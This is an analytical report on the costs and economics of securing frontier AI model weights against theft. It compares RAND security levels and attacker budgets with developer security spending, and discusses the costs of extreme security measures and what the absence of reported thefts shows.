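A distilled model is usually an incomplete substitute for the original. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, though it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. When the White House made its own accusations in April, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was also cautious. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) summarizes him as saying that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

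A thief with the weights has the whole model, including skills nobody thought to ask about, and can run it without the developer seeing the questions or cutting off access. These advantages may not justify the risk of a break-in for a rival that mainly wants a good coding assistant, but they could for a military that wants to use the best available model on secret material.

The difference is greatest for models that a company has not released. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and it may be some time before an open-weight model matches it. If a company uses its strongest model only internally, most of the discount in the table above disappears, and the thief's gain and the owner's loss could both be at their highest. Aschenbrenner and the SL5 Task Force had this kind of model in mind.

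A developer could therefore spend modestly on guarding a model that has been on sale for months and that rivals have already distilled, and spend much more on its unreleased replacement. This works only if the two are kept separate. If they share engineers, computers and passwords, a thief can use the weaker protection around the old model to reach the new one.

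## What developers spend and how it compares with the models

AI developers publish little about their security spending, and the most useful figure available is a share of staff. In its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The 5–10% therefore buys something close to RAND's SL3, with weaker protection against insiders.

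The figure is a forecast of what meeting the standard would take, not a count of current staff. It probably overstates the effort that goes into guarding weights, since security staff also protect customers' data, offices and research secrets. It also leaves out all security spending other than labor.

### Targets and levels reached

Anthropic's more recent goals have deadlines but no budgets. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October the company added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. By January 2027 it also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI systems to search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

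The July date may come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if the models arrive that early, they will still come several months before the improvements are due. It also writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It publishes only a redacted version of its plans, partly to avoid revealing its defences to attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how much the improvements will add.

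The commitments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Nevo criticised date from 2025, and either company may have changed its plans since.

Outside estimates of companies' security levels are informal. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own machines, which falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which exists because its members think security is too weak, but she also talks regularly to the companies' security staff.

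The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, concludes that the data centres now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

### What attackers can spend

RAND's 2024 scale gives each class of attacker a budget for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, uses the same figures.

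| Level needed to stop the attack | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion |

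These budgets do not include what attackers already have, which at the top two levels means a state's tools, legal protection and ability to intercept communications.

Few states could afford the operations in the last row. RAND cites a report that North Korea invests around $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, apparently per year, so a single top operation could cost more than the country's whole programme. The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. A budget of that size could cover a $1 billion operation spread over several years, but not many such operations.

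The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. In the ratio formula, the cost of blocking an attack rises in proportion to that budget. Real costs may rise less steeply, because some measures work against many kinds of attacker. Even so, a company that can easily afford SL3 is unlikely to reach SL5 by adding a few percent to its security budget each year.

### The price of going further

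The closest public figure for the cost of SL5 is Nevo's estimate that full-scale facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars. That is enormous compared with any security budget, but less so compared with the industry's spending on computing. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, some analysts expect the capital spending of the largest cloud companies to pass $1 trillion by 2027. If that is an annual figure, a $30 billion programme would take about 3% of one year's spending.

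Nevo's figure also covers more than the extra cost of security. It includes the land, power and chips that any full-scale AI data centre needs, and Nevo does not separate these from the shielding, guards and special hardware. The extra cost also depends on when a company adds the security. IAPS argues that building security features in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, and sometimes the only option. A company that builds ordinary data centres now therefore makes its future security more expensive.

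Some of the technology that SL5 requires is not yet for sale. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires chips that can keep a model's weights secret even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, and a developer cannot get them quickly by spending more in an emergency.

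A narrower version of SL5 may be available sooner. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not possible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed a design for SL5 facilities that would only run finished models, and argued that companies could build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects some of them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

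The two statements are compatible because the new design is so restrictive. The facilities would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A military could run a finished model there for months, but a developer that changes its software every day could not do its research there, and that research produces the most valuable weights. The design also has not been built yet, and RAND's next step is detailed engineering and prototypes.

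### Costs outside the security budget

Fixed software is one of several costs that would never appear in a security department's accounts. The draft SL5 standard would add others. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to test and sign all code before it runs on systems with direct access to the weights. All data from outside would have to wait for automated screening and human review. Two people would have to approve critical operations. Following each rule once would take little time, but researchers who run many experiments a day would have to do so constantly.

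Protecting research ideas would disrupt work even more. An idea can leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely heavily on compartments, which limit each employee to the projects they need to know about. At their fourth level, employees could work remotely only from approved fixed locations and could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, nobody could work remotely on protected ideas, travel would be restricted, some staff might live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The last rule would especially hinder AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

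The experts they consulted generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it was costly. They disagreed about whether the benefit of such measures justified the cost in a particular company.

Spending figures also leave out the effect of security on hiring, which Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. Thiergart shares their concern about losing foreign staff, and adds that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that government-style compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. Supporters of SL5 therefore do not think that developers should simply copy an intelligence agency.

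The cost of delay is easier to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* calculates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. The estimate concerns delays from permits and grid connections, but a delay for secure construction would cost the same. If shielding and vetting added six months, and the loss built up evenly, such a centre would lose about $250 million, on top of the cost of the shielding.

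Anthropic has begun to measure how much extreme security would hinder its research. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of targets it has met or changed, describes a prototype of what its main work would look like under such security. Anthropic postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 so that the same people could work on more immediate improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

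By October it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The company put most of its effort into finding out how much productivity it would lose, and less into physical security. It has not published the result with its other updates. That result would be more useful for choosing a security budget than the number of security staff, because losing a few percent of research could easily cost more than the whole security department.

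### What ordinary firms spend

Spending by ordinary companies offers a rough comparison. *Predation, protection, and productivity* (Besley and Mueller, 2017) uses World Bank surveys of more than 155,000 firms in 144 countries. Interviewers asked managers and owners what share of annual sales their firm spent on security and what share it lost to theft, robbery, vandalism or arson on its premises. The surveys excluded farms, small informal businesses and fully state-owned firms.

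The average firm spent 1.7% of its sales on security and lost 0.8%. About 62% of firms paid for security, but only 20% reported any loss.

Besley and Mueller then estimated how much output countries lose in total. In their model, each firm divides its workers between production and protection, and more protection lets it keep a larger share of its output. They compared each country with South Korea, which had the least crime and protection spending by their measure. On average, countries lost about 2.4% of the surveyed firms' output, and around a fifth lost more than 4%.

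About two thirds of the average loss came from protection. Even if thieves made full use of everything they took, so that society lost none of the goods, output would still be 1.6% lower because people were guarding things instead of making them. When Besley and Mueller assume that crime also discourages managers from making their firms more productive, the average loss roughly doubles, to 5.2%.

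The damage from predation also depends on which firms are at risk. Large firms suffer proportionately more from predation in Mexico than in China, which pushes workers away from those firms. Besley and Mueller estimate that Mexico's output would rise by about 3.5% if its firms had the Chinese pattern of protection. AI developers fit the Mexican pattern, since the most productive ones have the weights most worth stealing.

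In the illustrative models in earlier sections, a producer that tolerates theft optimally loses as much to thieves as it spends on guarding, while one that deters theft loses nothing. On average, firms in the survey lost about half as much as they spent, as a mixture of the two policies would produce. Many other explanations would also fit, and the survey's losses include vandalism, from which nobody gains.

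Estimates of how much labour goes into protection depend heavily on what counts as guarding. Besley and Mueller report that about 2.2% of employed Americans worked in protective services in 2014. They also cite a 2006 study by Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles that found much higher numbers for "guard labour", a category that included police, prison guards, soldiers, supervisors in firms and even the unemployed.

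An AI company's security share also depends on who is counted. Anthropic's 5–10% is two to five times the American share for protective services. A definition like Jayadev and Bowles's would raise it further by also counting managers who approve access requests and engineers who review one another's code for security.

### From a share of staff to a share of resources

The economic models use security's share of all resources, and staff may account for only a small part of a developer's costs. If a company spends 80% of its money on computing and 20% on staff, having 10% of its staff work on security takes only 2% of its resources.

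The table gives a range for a developer with $5 billion a year, the size used in earlier examples. It assumes that 5–10% of staff work on security, that they earn average pay, and that the company spends as much on security tools, contractors and buildings as it does on their pay. Only the 5–10% comes from a developer's accounts.

| Staff as a share of all costs | Pay of security staff, as a share of resources | Total security spending, as a share of resources | Total in dollars |
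|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5–1% | 1–2% | $50–100 million |
| 20% | 1–2% | 2–4% | $100–200 million |
| 40% | 2–4% | 4–8% | $200–400 million |

If the security rules also slow everything else by 5%, security uses between 6% and 13% of resources in total. In nearly every case in the table, the slowdown would make up more of that total than all the visible spending.

For comparison, the next table gives the developer example's recommendations against the attackers on RAND's scale, based on the earlier rules for tolerating and deterring theft. It assumes a single attacker that values the output as much as the developer does and spends its whole budget in one year if that pays.

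| Attacker's budget | Best spending if θ = 0.25 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $35 million | $70 million | $137 million |
| $10 million | $109 million | $214 million | $409 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The visible spending of $50–400 million covers most of the recommendations in the first two rows but falls far short of every figure in the third. On these assumptions, a developer with 5–10% of its staff in security is spending about the right amount against criminals and perhaps against routine state operations, but much too little to deter a state that makes the developer a top-priority target. This matches what Anthropic said its standard would do, though partly by luck, because different assumptions about pay and equipment would change the spending range substantially.

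A larger developer, with $50 billion a year and the same share of spending going to security, would have a security budget of $0.5–4 billion. If the attacker still has only $1 billion, the model's recommended budget is about $3.3 billion when θ is 0.25, which is within that range, and about $6.1 billion when θ is 1, which is above it. However, a state might well spend more to steal from a larger company.

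### Why spending does not reveal θ

A developer that spends 4% of its resources on security and has suffered no thefts may be spending enough to deter them, but the absence of thefts doesn't prove it. If 4% is enough, θ could be no more than about 0.04, and defence would have a huge advantage.

But the same $200 million could be the best budget in very different circumstances. If θ is 0.25, it is right for a developer that tolerates some theft by an attacker with about $35 million. If θ is 4, it is right against an attacker with about $2 million. Under the expected-loss rule, with the simple breach function from earlier, it is right for a developer that ignores θ and expects to lose about $1 billion without extra security. The developer may also have made a mistake or copied its competitors.

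Data from many companies would not necessarily help to estimate θ. Besley and Mueller found that countries where firms spend more on protection also have higher losses. Among firms in the same sector, place and year, those that put more labour into protection also tend to lose more. The likely reason is that firms in more danger hire more guards. Anyone who estimated θ without allowing for this would conclude that protection has no effect on losses or increases them.

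Controlled test attacks would be more informative. A company could give the same team the same budget against weaker and stronger defences and measure how its success changed. Anthropic has done something similar with the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Its automated attack system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. Those tests didn't involve stealing weights, but they suggest that AI can make some attacks much cheaper. If AI did the same for break-ins and helped defenders less, θ would rise without any change in security spending.

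### The record of theft

The public record cannot settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, but that finding is now a year old. The report did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. The leaks RAND counted involved a Meta model in 2023 and, arguably, a Mistral model in early 2024.

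The absence of known thefts could mean that deterrence has worked, that attackers tried and failed, or that they had better targets. It could also mean that thefts have gone undetected, since a spy agency would want to keep them secret. RAND notes that most advanced, state-style intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

The absence of publicly reported thefts is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if most thefts would become public. The table gives the probability that the public would hear of no thefts if five developers each operated for three years, for a total of 15 developer-years. The figures are illustrative and treat each developer-year as independent.

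| Annual chance of theft at each developer | No known theft, if 10% of thefts become public | No known theft, if 80% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 93% | 54% |
| 20% | 74% | 7% |

If each of the five companies had a 20% annual risk of losing its weights, there would be three thefts in three years on average. If most thefts became public, three years without a reported theft would be strong evidence against a risk that high. If only a tenth became public, three years without a report would be only slightly more likely with perfect security than with three thefts.

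The lack of reported thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals and activists have rarely stolen frontier models, because anyone who sold one or posted it online would probably attract attention within days. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which could use stolen weights in secret for years. These agencies are also the attackers against whom current spending looks smallest.
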